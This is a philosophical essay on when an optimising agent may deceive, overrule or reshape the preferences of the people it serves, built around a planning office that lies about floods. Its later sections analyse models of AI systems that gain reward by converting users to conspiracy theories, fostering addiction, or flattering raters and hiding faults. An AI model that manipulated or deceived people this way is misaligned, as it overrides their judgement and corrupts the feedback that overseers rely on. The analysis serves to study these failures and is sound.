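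Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, replies that moral rules must be suitable for teaching, for guiding people's reactions as well as their acts, and for justifying those acts to others. He points out that if people should also judge blame and punishment by their results, it could, strangely, be right to do something and also right for everyone else to punish the person for doing it. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer agree that rules should guide people's decisions and make up public morality. He argues that if nobody should blame people for following the best public rules, there is strong reason to think that those same rules separate permissible acts from wrong ones.

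De Lazari-Radek and Singer had already accepted that praise and punishment are separate acts with their own consequences, so they can say that the planning office was right to lie and that the residents would be right to dismiss it for lying. The two judgments are consistent, but they make "right" much less useful to the residents. When residents ask whether the office acted rightly, they usually also want to know whether to hold the lie against it.

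### Officials who hide their reasons

Kogelmann (2021), in *Government House Moral Theory*, considers a version of publicity that forbids public officials to hide the reasons and moral theories behind their policies. Under this rule, a utilitarian minister could not defend her policy by appealing to another moral theory. Kogelmann finds that the rule's supporters have offered little argument for it. He tries to build a case from Williams's work, but concludes that none of the resulting arguments rules out secret rationales.

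But hiding a rationale is different from giving false evidence. Suppose the minister wants a sea wall because it maximises welfare but defends it by appealing to residents' right to safety. Residents can still judge the wall on its merits if the flood figures are true, and they might accept her stated reason even though it didn't motivate her. False figures would prevent them from judging the wall properly, whichever moral theory they applied. Kogelmann may therefore be right that a blanket ban on secret rationales lacks a justification, but a ban on misleading evidence is much easier to defend.

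Hiding a policy's rationale can still do harm over a series of decisions. Residents who think the minister cares about rights will expect her to oppose the next policy that violates rights. If she supports it because the welfare figures have changed, the residents will have relied on a commitment she never had.

### What secrecy stops an agent from learning

De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend esoteric morality but think consequentialists should usually avoid it, for several reasons. A society works better when people share a moral code and trust one another to follow it. Elites tend to feel superior and find it easy to justify their own privileges. Children have to learn morality in public, and people who never hear the real reasons for a rule get little practice in questioning it.

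Of their reasons, the most important for an optimiser is that secrecy prevents correction. They picture white colonial administrators in cane chairs debating how best to govern the local people. The administrators can consult each other and the imperial government, but they cannot ask the people they are manipulating what they think of it. The administrators tend to persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone, and none of them has a reason to disagree.

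Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, turns this practical worry into an argument about evidence. Acting on any moral theory burdens some people and benefits others. Cholbi argues that to know whether a burden is reasonable, a theorist needs to hear from those who bear it, because outsiders cannot fully imagine experiences such as childbirth or the destruction of one's home. He accepts that such testimony can be mistaken. Dickens's Scrooge finds ordinary moral demands excessive and fails to notice how heavily his own demands weigh on his clerk, Bob Cratchit. But Cholbi thinks even Scrooge's testimony counts for something until others give reasons against it.

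An agent could accept all this and still keep secrets. The planning office might sincerely ask residents how much it would hurt to leave their homes, then lie to them about the floods. Cholbi anticipates this reply and answers that an agent that relies on people's judgement about their burdens has no good ground for ignoring their judgement about the rest of its theory. This step is weaker than the previous one, because people have special knowledge of what a loss would be like for them but not of probability or moral philosophy.

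The office would find it hard to ask residents about one burden on them, that of having made a major decision based on a lie. It could put the question hypothetically, or to people in another town. But it couldn't ask the residents how this deception affects them without revealing it, so it would have to rely on its own guess about a burden it had imposed.

Cholbi also answers Eggleston's disaster argument. People who all accept a theory might agree that some of them should stop using it to make decisions in an emergency, much as a constitution may let a president suspend some of its provisions in a crisis. This arrangement is public because everyone knows the theory and has agreed to the exception, so it doesn't cover an agent that decides alone and tells nobody.

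### An agent that is never caught and seldom wrong

There are two kinds of objections to secret policies. The consequentialist objection is that secrecy leads to worse outcomes because it destroys trust and prevents correction. The other is that an agent owes people reasons they can assess, regardless of outcomes. This second objection applies even to an agent that nobody ever catches and that is seldom wrong.

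The argument from trust is weak against it because, as in the coastal town, lies damage trust only if somebody discovers or suspects them.

The argument from lost correction gets weaker as the agent makes fewer mistakes. Suppose that a sound plan does an amount of good *g* and a mistaken plan an amount of harm *h*. If the agent acts secretly, every plan goes ahead. If it acts openly, public debate stops 30 per cent of the sound plans and 80 per cent of the mistaken ones. When one plan in ten is mistaken, openness produces the better results only if

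0.8 × 0.1 × *h* > 0.3 × 0.9 × *g*

which means that *h* has to be more than about 3.4 times *g*. When one plan in a hundred is mistaken, *h* has to be more than about 37 times *g*, and when one in a thousand is, about 375 times. These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Lost correction gives a very reliable agent a reason to be open only about plans that would be disastrous if it were wrong.

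It is hard for anyone, including the agent, to know that it is so reliable. An agent that hides its policies will hear few complaints about them whether it makes few mistakes or many. The colonial administrators probably also thought they were seldom wrong. In the thought experiment, the reader knows the error rate, but a real agent has to estimate it from evidence that its secrecy has reduced, so it should be less confident than its record suggests. Lost correction therefore remains a serious objection to trusting any real agent of this kind, though it would have little force against the imaginary one.

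Even under both assumptions, a lie that never comes out harms anyone who wants not to be deceived, at least on a preference theory of well-being, though not for a hedonist like Sidgwick. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that most people strongly want politicians and doctors not to deceive them, which gives a preference utilitarian a further reason against secret policies. If a secret policy did enough good, though, that would outweigh this reason.

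The independent objection holds even if nobody detects the deception and the agent makes no error. However well things turn out for Ann, she can complain that the agent used her decision to get a result and hid what might have given her reason to refuse. Similarly, T. M. Scanlon says that moral principles are those that "no one could reasonably reject". In Onora O'Neill's Kantian explanation, a deceiver acts on a principle that his victim cannot share, because the deception works only if she doesn't know about it.

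De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that their own article tries to justify esoteric morality to other people, so in one sense they meet Scanlon's demand. People could accept some secrecy in advance. They might agree, for example, that officials may play down a fire in a crowded theatre to prevent a crush. But then the general rule is public and passes Kant's test. If residents would reject a rule as soon as they heard it, the office cannot claim to have justified it to them, however good its reasons seem to others.

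A consequentialist can still deny that an agent owes anyone such reasons when deception does more good. Eggleston's charge of question-begging is fair against people who treat publicity as a formal test that a theory must pass before anyone considers its merits. But the claim that an agent owes people reasons is a moral claim, as is the claim that only outcomes matter, so neither side can refute the other just by pointing out that it starts from an assumption.

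Only the independent objection therefore survives intact, though it may have limits. Some Kantians would refuse to deceive people even to prevent a catastrophe. Others think the duty not to deceive is weaker in extreme circumstances. They could allow the lie that saves a whole country, as in the story of the genius and the television crew, and still condemn a planner who misleads voters to save a few more lives in expectation.

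## When should collective welfare override what people say they want?

People may still disagree with an agent after hearing its reasons. The residents of the coastal town could hear the planning office's honest case, believe its flood figures and still vote to stay. Whether the office should accept the vote depends on how collective welfare relates to what people want. If welfare consists in people getting what they want, the vote is evidence about what the office is trying to maximise. If welfare is something else, even a sincere and well-informed vote could be a mistake.

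### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi argued that collective welfare is a sum built from individual preferences. He measured those preferences on a scale that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived from choices between gambles. Suppose Ann's worst outcome scores 0 and her best scores 1. If she is indifferent between getting a middling outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, the middling outcome scores 0.7. If her preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, she will prefer whichever gamble has the higher expected score.

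The theorem applies to a society with a fixed population and has three premises.

1. Each member has preferences among gambles that are consistent in this sense.
2. The person making the moral judgement also ranks gambles consistently.
3. If at least one member prefers option A to option B and nobody prefers B to A, then A is morally better than B. Economists call this the Pareto condition.

It follows that the moral ranking must have the form

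*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *aₙuₙ*

where each *u* is one person's score and each weight *a* is positive. If the ranking must also treat everyone alike, the weights are equal and *W* is a simple sum.

Suppose, for example, that a planner who cares about equality adds up the square roots of people's scores, so that gains to the worse off count for more. A coin toss would give either Ann or Ben 100 and the other nothing. The alternative would give each of them 49 for certain. Both prefer the toss because it gives each of them an expected score of 50. But the planner values either result of the toss at 10 (√100 + √0) and the certain alternative at 14 (√49 + √49), and so overrules them both. According to the theorem, only a weighted sum avoids every conflict of this kind.

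A planner who accepts the three premises may therefore overrule some people for the sake of others, but may never overrule everyone at once. Egalitarians can reply that they would overrule both Ann and Ben, because the toss is certain to leave one of them with nothing. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, counts this as a principled reason to reject the third premise. Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967 on the grounds that, when only one person can have a benefit, a sum gives the same value to handing it to Ann as to tossing a coin between her and Ben, although the toss seems fairer.

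Unanimity also carries less weight when it rests on contradictory beliefs. Residents might all support a barrier that would divert flood water to one side of the harbour, because those in the east believe the water would go west and those in the west believe it would go east. One side must be wrong. Greaves reports that Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argued that people are sovereign over their tastes but that their beliefs about facts deserve less deference. The planning office would therefore have a good reason to delay the vote and tell both sides where the water would go.

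### Does the sum measure welfare?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted for the sake of argument that Harsanyi had shown the overall good to be a sum of these scores, but they doubted that the scores measured welfare. Ann's score of 0.7 describes a choice between gambles, and it doesn't obviously follow that the middling outcome takes her 70 per cent of the way from her worst life to her best. Perhaps it takes her only halfway, and she scores it at 0.7 because she dislikes risk.

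The difference can determine whether a policy should go ahead. Suppose a plan would move Ann from her middling outcome to her worst and raise Ben's welfare by 0.6 on either scale. If Ann loses 0.7, the plan lowers *W* by 0.1 and the planner should drop it. If she loses 0.5, the plan raises *W* by 0.1 and the planner should overrule her.

Harsanyi defended his scale in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). His example is Mr X, who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the price, so Harsanyi infers that winning must matter to Mr X at least 1,000 times as much as losing $5 does, perhaps because he needs the deposit for a car. He thinks the risks people will take for something indicate how much they want it. This is plausible for someone who risks his life to escape a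 government that has barred him from university, but less convincing for Mr X, who may simply enjoy lotteries.

Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing tentatively that words like "well-being" did not refer to one definite quantity before decision theory existed. If so, Harsanyi had no established scale to misread, and the dispute is mostly about what a word means. But then the planning office is following a reasonable convention when it puts Ann's loss at 0.7 rather than 0.5, and can't claim to have discovered the figure. If that convention determines whether Ann keeps her home, she has good reason to want a say in it.

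The office also has to compare Ann's scores with Ben's. Harsanyi thought people do this by imagining themselves in someone else's position, with that person's tastes, education and background. The method assumes that people who are alike in these respects have similar feelings, which he admitted nobody can verify by observation. But he argued that people have to make such comparisons anyway, as when a family has one nut left at the end of a trip and must decide who needs it most. A parent who misjudges this will probably find out at once, but an office comparing how attached 6,000 residents are to their homes could easily make a much larger mistake without noticing.

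### Which preferences count?

In his essay, Harsanyi distinguishes *manifest* preferences, which people reveal in their behaviour, from *true* preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for rational choice. He would add up only people's true preferences, not whatever they ask for. He still held that in judging what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

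In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi uses the example of Ron to argue for correcting preferences that rest on false beliefs. Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, which is useless against it, because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A. Ron's goal is to recover, and giving him B would defeat that goal. Harsanyi also sets aside preferences he calls spurious, such as a neurotic's urge to keep washing his hands, or a taste someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable.

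But nobody can observe what Ron would want if he knew everything relevant. Harsanyi calls such preferences theoretical constructs, and in hard cases he falls back on what people conclude after careful thought. If a drug addict decides on reflection to break the habit and seeks medical help, that is his real preference even if he keeps giving in. If he decides on reflection to continue, observers must accept that as his real preference too. Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly in torment. A planner that assumed every informed patient wants less pain would have been wrong about him. Correcting preferences in this way leaves a planner little discretion if it has to ask people and wait for a considered answer, but much more if it works out the answer itself.

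Sen and Williams add that people may never come to want what they would ideally want, so a policy that satisfied these "true" preferences could leave them permanently dissatisfied. Sen and Williams see this as a large step away from the idea that first made utilitarianism attractive, that it must be sensible to bring about what people want.

Harsanyi's second correction excludes antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. Without this exclusion, the pleasure of enough sadists could justify torturing someone.

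Resentment is a harder case. Suppose the town's poorer residents object because the office plans to protect the rich district first. The office might classify their objection as envy and leave it out of *W*, or as a complaint about unfairness and include it. It cannot settle this by arithmetic, and a purely formal rule would not help much either. Sen and Williams point out that a planner who excluded every preference that refers negatively to other preferences would also exclude many moral attitudes, including Harsanyi's own objection to envy.

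They also describe how the two corrections could combine. Most utilitarians think other moral outlooks are confused, so a planner that is allowed to ignore preferences based on confused thinking might end up ignoring every preference that comes from a non-utilitarian morality. It would then exclude residents who would reject the move because officials had lied about it, and they are the people most likely to object to covert manipulation.

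Harsanyi would not have let a planner go so far. He was a rule utilitarian who assessed each moral rule on the assumption that everybody would know its content, so his method could not support a secret rule of exaggerating floods. He also counted free choice as a benefit in itself. If one action would produce welfare of 40 and another 30, he thought a person could permissibly take the second as long as free choice was worth at least 10. He meant this to spare individuals from having to do the most useful thing at every moment, even when they would rather read a novel. A planner that applied the same allowance to the town would sometimes accept a vote it thought mistaken.

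### Prude, Lewd and one book

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) showed that the Pareto condition, which Harsanyi called "hardly objectionable", can conflict with even a very small amount of personal liberty. Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. According to Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020), Prude would like nobody to read the book but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it but would be even more pleased to see Prude forced to.

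| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| **Lewd** | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose a liberal society lets each of them decide whether to read the book himself, and also follows any preference they share.

1. "Nobody reads it" and "Prude reads it" differ only in what Prude does, so his preference decides. Society ranks nobody reading above Prude reading.
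2. "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what Lewd does, so his preference decides. Society ranks Lewd reading above nobody reading.
3. Both of them prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto condition society ranks Prude reading above Lewd reading.

Society therefore prefers nobody reading to Prude reading, Prude reading to Lewd reading, and Lewd reading to nobody reading. Econlib describes this as a cycle. Whichever option society picks, it ranks another one higher.

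Sen proved that no method of ranking options can always avoid such cycles if it accepts any combination of individual preferences, follows unanimous ones, and lets at least two people each decide between at least one pair of options. Liberty and unanimity do not conflict in every society. They conflict here because Prude and Lewd each care about what the other reads. Mapping Ignorance, a science website, reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has since shown that a similar conflict can arise even when people describe the same events in different ways.

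Harsanyi's planner avoids the cycle by ranking options by their total scores. Suppose Prude gives a score of 10 to nobody reading the book, 4 to reading it himself and 0 to Lewd reading it. Lewd gives 10 to Prude reading it, 6 to reading it himself and 0 to nobody reading it. The totals are 14 if Prude reads it, 10 if nobody does and 6 if Lewd does. The planner therefore makes Prude read the book, and Prude loses his say over his own reading.

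Such a planner could also deceive the two men. If it left them alone, Prude would refuse the book and Lewd would read it, for a total of 6. The planner could instead tell Lewd that the book was lost and give it to Prude in the dust jacket of a collection of sermons. Both men prefer Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it, so each would get an outcome he ranks higher. But neither agreed to be deceived, and Prude would have thrown the book away if he had known what it was.

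Two main ways to resolve this conflict respect liberty. One is to deny that unanimous preferences should always decide the outcome. Sen and Williams suggest that a desire about one's own reading may matter more morally than an equally strong desire about somebody else's. The planner must then decide which desires concern a person's own life, which again gives it some discretion. For example, a resident's desire for the whole street to stay together is partly about herself and partly about her neighbours.

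The other way is to let Prude and Lewd make a bargain in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. Each would be tempted to break it, and somebody might have to check that Prude reads the book. But two people can prefer the same outcome without consenting to every way of bringing it about, and the bargain, unlike the planner's trick, lets either of them refuse.

### Delegates and trustees

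A planner can take people's instructions seriously without always obeying them. In 1774, Edmund Burke told the Bristol voters who had just elected him to Parliament that a representative owes them his judgement, and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". Burke was describing a *trustee*, who votes for whatever he judges best, rather than a *delegate*, who votes as constituents instruct. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to AI systems that act for people, and tests language models in both roles.

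Burke rightly pointed out that voters give instructions before they have heard the debate. Instructions may also not cover the question that comes up, or may be impossible to follow together, as when residents demand a sea wall, lower taxes and no new debt. A delegate then has to use judgement. But a trustee's judgement may be mistaken or reflect the interests of their own class or party. It is most useful on questions where study helps, such as how high a wall should be, and least useful on whether a view of the sea is worth some danger, because the residents already know what the view means to them.

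Burke's kind of trustee does not need to deceive anyone. Burke told his constituents that he might vote against their wishes, and they could remove him if they disliked the results. In 1780 he withdrew from the Bristol election when he saw that he would lose.

A planning office acting openly as a trustee would announce that it was moving the town despite the vote, if the law allowed it, and would take the blame if the move went badly. A delegate office would accept the result. The office that exaggerates the floods follows its own judgement like a trustee, but engineers a favourable vote to look like a delegate. If the move goes badly, it can tell the residents that they chose it.

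### What people would want if they knew more

A trustee who votes against his constituents' wishes can appeal to their idealised preferences. Ron's pneumonia shows why this is attractive, since most of what people ask for is a means to something else, and they can be wrong about which means will work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, extended the idea to humanity as a whole in 2004. He proposed that a very powerful AI should be guided by people's *extrapolated volition*, which Fulay and colleagues describe as the values people would hold if they were better informed and more rational and had more time to deliberate. Yudkowsky wanted the system to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. The proposal would avoid permanently fixing one generation's moral opinions and prevent the system's designers from imposing their own.

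In Yudkowsky's own example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this could tell Fred, let him look inside both boxes, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. All four would get Fred the diamond, but only the first two give him the information and leave the decision with him. Knowing what Fred would ideally want is therefore not enough to know how to treat him, unless his idealised preferences also cover how he wants to be helped.

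Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden make a more basic objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They criticise economists who treat a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's choices. These economists try to remove the distortions and recover the preferences underneath. Infante and his colleagues argue that psychology gives no reason to believe that such an agent exists, or that removing errors would leave a single consistent set of preferences.

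A student in a cafeteria might take fruit when the fruit is at eye level and cake when the cake is. She knows how much sugar each contains and has made no mistake in logic. She may have had no settled preference before she saw the display. If so, better reasoning would not reveal which she really prefers. A manager who claims that the fruit satisfies her true preference has probably substituted his own view of what she should eat.

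This objection is much weaker in Ron's case. He has a settled aim of recovering, and he is wrong about a fact that a doctor can check. Idealisation works well when people have a clear end and a mistaken belief about how to reach it. A planner that has to invent the end before it can correct the means is a strong paternalist rather than a weak one, even if it says it is giving people what they want.

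The coastal town example involves both kinds of question. If residents want to stay because they think the last flood was the highest possible, the office can correct them. If they know the risk and want to stay because their families have always lived there, more facts may not change their minds. Some might decide to leave after visiting the new site, and others might become more determined to stay after walking round the old harbour. If the office could choose which of these experiences counted as being "better informed", it could often choose the answer too, even before it began to change the residents' wishes.

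### Could a planner be right when everyone disagrees?

Suppose the residents learn all the facts, think hard for a year and still vote to stay, but the office says they are wrong about what is good for them. Whether the office could be right is a question for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what makes claims about value true, if anything does.

On one view, what is good does not depend on anybody's attitudes. A whole town could then be unanimous, well informed and still mistaken about what is good, much as it could be mistaken about the age of the cliffs. Sen and Williams give some support to this view when they note that people under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, although freedom would still be valuable for them. They also find it odd to answer "What is most valuable?" with "Whatever I would choose", because people ordinarily try to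 choose things that are already valuable.

On the other view, what is good for people depends on what they would endorse under suitable conditions. Its defenders can explain the oppressed person's case by saying that she would want freedom if she had not learned to be afraid. They can also criticise hasty or ignorant choices. But if the conditions are suitable and the residents still endorse staying, the office has no further standard for showing that they are wrong about their own good. It would have to argue that they had missed a fact, or that staying would harm other people, such as the crews sent to rescue them.

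Metaethics does not settle which theory of well-being a planner should use. A planner who believes it is an attitude-independent truth that people's lives go well when they get what they want would still have to follow their preferences. A planner who looks beyond preferences can still respect people's control over their lives. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, defines value by what adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, but also requires that it preserve their agency.

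If what is good does not depend on anyone's attitudes, a planner could be right when everyone else disagrees, but that does not make it likely. Suppose a planning office judges yes-or-no questions about the good correctly 90 per cent of the time, an ordinary resident does so 75 per cent of the time, and both answers are equally likely before anyone gives an opinion. Three residents who have thought about a question independently all disagree with the office. The office's record gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of its answer, and the residents' records give odds of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1 against it. The probability that the office is right is then 9/(9 + 27), or 25 per cent. If the three had all copied one neighbour's opinion, it would be 9/(9 + 3), or 75 per cent. An office that believes in objective value therefore has a strong reason to find out what residents think when nobody has steered them.

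Even if the office is right that moving would be better for them, it needs a further argument to justify lying. Dworkin argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that an intended benefit does not by itself determine whether an act is permissible, because the means also matter. A Kantian can hold that the good is entirely independent of people's attitudes and still hold that lying to them is wrong. To justify the lie, the office would need the separate premise that only outcomes matter, and figures showing that deception leads to better ones. A planner could accept that premise whether or not they think the good depends on people's attitudes.

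The attitude-dependent view does not excuse the planning office's deception on the grounds that residents would endorse it if they knew better. People can agree in advance to a general rule that permits such deception, as with the fire in the crowded theatre, but these residents have not. The office could find out what informed residents would endorse by informing them, but instead it gives them false flood figures and guesses. If the value of moving depends on what residents would endorse when they know the facts, the lie also prevents them from forming the judgement the office claims to follow.

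## What if the optimiser can change what people want?

So far the planning office could lie about the floods, accept the vote or overrule it, but it didn't change the residents' love of the harbour. Suppose it now has ten years and control of the schools, the local television station and the town's festivals, and uses them to make people fonder of the hills inland and less fond of the sea. It then publishes accurate flood figures and holds a vote, and the residents sincerely choose to move.

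An agent that aims to satisfy people's preferences can raise its score by changing those preferences to fit the world as it is. Nothing in the objective rules this out, and it may be easier than changing the world to give people what they want. If preferences change as the agent acts, it could satisfy those people had before it acted, those they have at each moment, or those they will have once it has finished, and these may require opposite policies. Ruan adds that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create, so people's choices are not always independent evidence of their welfare.

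### Wants that adapt to circumstances

Preferences also change without any planner. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which shift, without the person intending it, to fit what she can get. He contrasted them with character planning, in which someone deliberately works on her own tastes. A runner with an injured knee who sets out to enjoy swimming is planning her character, while one who finds that she never really liked running may just be adapting.

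Amartya Sen worried that adaptation distorts measures of welfare. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often learn to want little. Suppose a labourer wants two meals a day and gets them, while a rich man wants ten holidays a year and gets six. A planner who measures welfare by the share of their wants that people satisfy will conclude that the rich man needs help more than the labourer does. The planner could also improve the figures for other poor people just by waiting until they stop hoping for anything better.

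Adaptation isn't always bad. Someone who goes blind, for example, may come to value music more and lead a good life. But we can't use high satisfaction scores to tell her apart from the labourer, because both now want what they have.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines someone offering to improve your life by deliberately giving you a new desire. They would inject you with an addictive drug, and you would wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection, which you would always have. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and the craving hurts only if you leave it unsatisfied for an hour. If satisfied desires simply add up, the drug would improve your life by adding a strong satisfied desire every day until you die, yet hardly anyone would accept the offer.

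Parfit's remedy was to count only people's *global* preferences, which concern their lives as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction, so the injections don't make your life go better. This works as long as the agent can't change global preferences. An agent that could also make you prefer a life with the addiction would pass Parfit's test.

In another of his cases, a young Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. Afraid that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which he can cancel only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse even if he begs her later. Years later, he does. She can keep her promise to the young man or do what her husband now wants, and telling her to satisfy his preferences does not help her decide.

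Gentle influences can change preferences too. Defenders of nudges often claim that nudges influence only what people do. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) reply in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that behaviour often comes first and then creates the preference. A student who takes fruit every day because it is at eye level may come to like fruit. The cafeteria manager can then truthfully say that the student is getting what she prefers, even though the placement of the fruit helped create that preference.

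### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a mathematical form. In the usual model of an agent that makes a series of decisions, a single reward function scores each action, and the agent tries to make the total as large as possible. Carroll and colleagues replace this with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person could be in. If θ stands for a state of mind, then

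*R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*)

is the score that the person would give to action *a* in situation *s* while in that state. A state of mind includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The agent's actions can change both *s* and θ, so before it can add up the scores, somebody has to decide which θ judges each step.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first. He scores being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10, and he would not want to see them even if he came to believe them. If the system shows them to him, he becomes a believer and scores seeing more of them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Whenever the system leaves him alone, he returns to his original views.

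Suppose Bob judges each step according to his state of mind at that step. The original Bob then judges the first conspiracy theory, and the converted Bob judges all the later ones.

| Number of steps | Total if the system leaves Bob alone | Total if it always shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Converting Bob is therefore the better strategy once the system plans for at least three steps. The system converts him because the converted Bob gives higher scores, and its objective need not favour any particular belief.

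The original Bob would score the whole ten-step plan at −1,000 and being left alone at 100, while the converted Bob would score the plan at 1,000 and being left alone at −1,000. No plan is best by both standards, and Carroll and colleagues call such a problem *normatively ambiguous*.

Someone might object that if Bob really hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first step at −10,000, so that later gains would take a long time to outweigh it. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to win back the advantage, the original Bob could respond again, and so on indefinitely. Adding the scores also assumes that a score of 100 means the same to both Bobs. Harsanyi's planner needed a similar assumption to compare Ann with Ben, and it is no easier to check when the comparison is between one man's earlier and later selves.

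A different story with the same numbers can reverse the intuition. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energetic, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she would want the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people who would protect the original Bob would side with the energetic Diana, although some would say the trainer should respect her wish to rest.

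The two cases are identical in the model, because it contains only the scores and how actions change them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no general formula built from these alone can guarantee the right answer in both. They accept that a fuller model could in principle include that Bob has come to believe falsehoods while Diana has merely become more active, but they doubt that designers could collect every morally relevant fact. Somebody would still have to decide which facts were relevant.

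### Planning further ahead

A theorem by Carroll and colleagues suggests that a benevolent optimiser that cares about the long run may be more likely to exploit people than an advertiser who wants a sale today. The theorem covers a person with two possible states of mind who cannot return to the original one after changing, in a world without chance. Each step is scored by the state of mind the person is in at the time. Suppose the average score per step that the agent could eventually get from the changed person is higher than the best average it could get without changing her. Then, if the agent plans far enough ahead, every best plan changes her.

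This happens because the loss from changing her is limited, while the gain grows without limit. If the change loses 1,000 once and then gains 1 a day, an agent that plans two years ahead leaves her alone, but one that plans three years ahead changes her. If the initial loss is larger, the gains just take longer to exceed it. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he goes back to his old views when the system leaves him alone, but his case follows the same pattern.

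Planning further ahead can also remove a reason to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues model a website that recommends either news or clickbait. Clickbait wins the next click, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which reduces the site's later rewards. A site that optimises only for the next click always chooses clickbait. One that plans over several steps recommends news until the last step, when there are no later rewards to lose. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

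So a longer planning horizon discourages manipulation whose effects the person eventually resents, and encourages manipulation whose effects she comes to like. It could also replace one problem with another. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a recommender that plans further ahead stops using clickbait but learns how to make its users addicted.

### Which self should judge?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for scoring an agent's plans, and find that each either permits bad influence or prevents too much. In one of their test cases, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate it. The table shows what an agent would do under four of the rules when Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories and Diana starts out tired.

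| Who judges the plan | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her alone |
| The person at each step | Show conspiracy theories | Leave him alone | Nudge her |
| The person at the end | Show conspiracy theories | Push him into poetry until the last step | Nudge her |
| Every self the person could become | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |

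An agent that judges outcomes by people's initial preferences, as the young Russian asked his wife to do, gains nothing from their later approval, but it can still have reason to change them. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the agent meets him, the agent keeps him that way, and if he begins to doubt them it converts him back. It changes Derek because it is serving his original ambition, and it goes on encouraging him to write while he is miserable, at −10 a step by his own later judgement. Carroll and colleagues show that the agent's plan would stay the same however great this misery was.

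Judging each moment by the person who lives through it handles Derek well, because his future unhappiness counts. It fails with Bob.

Final judgements have some appeal because people often understand their lives better in retrospect. But they also give a manipulator the most freedom, because earlier objections don't count. Converting Bob is then worthwhile even over a single step, since after the agent shows him one conspiracy theory, he looks back on it with approval and gives it 100. Carroll and colleagues see something similar in the standard training of chatbots, where people rate answers after reading them. A chatbot can earn a better rating by giving a more useful answer, but also by flattering the reader or hiding the answer's faults.

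The designers could instead judge every outcome by the preferences a person has in one chosen state of mind. If they choose the original Bob and the energetic Diana, the agent leaves Bob alone and nudges Diana, as many people would want. But the designers have then made the moral decision themselves. They could use idealised preferences, though nobody can observe them. Even well-chosen preferences might favour plans that turn the person into someone who hates the result, as the ambitious Derek does.

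Another rule judges each step by the preferences the person would have had at that time if the agent had never acted. People's preferences could then mature, and the agent would gain nothing from their later approval of its influence. But the agent would still push Derek into poetry, because without its help he would never learn to hate poetry. It would also have no reason to help people grow more than they would have alone, as a good teacher or therapist does.

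Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule. A plan passes only if every self the person could become would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, the agent picks one that it cannot improve for one self without making it worse for another. This protects Bob, because his original self vetoes the conspiracy theories. But it also stops the trainer from helping Diana, because her tired self vetoes the nudge. When a person's possible selves disagree a great deal, doing nothing may be the only plan that passes.

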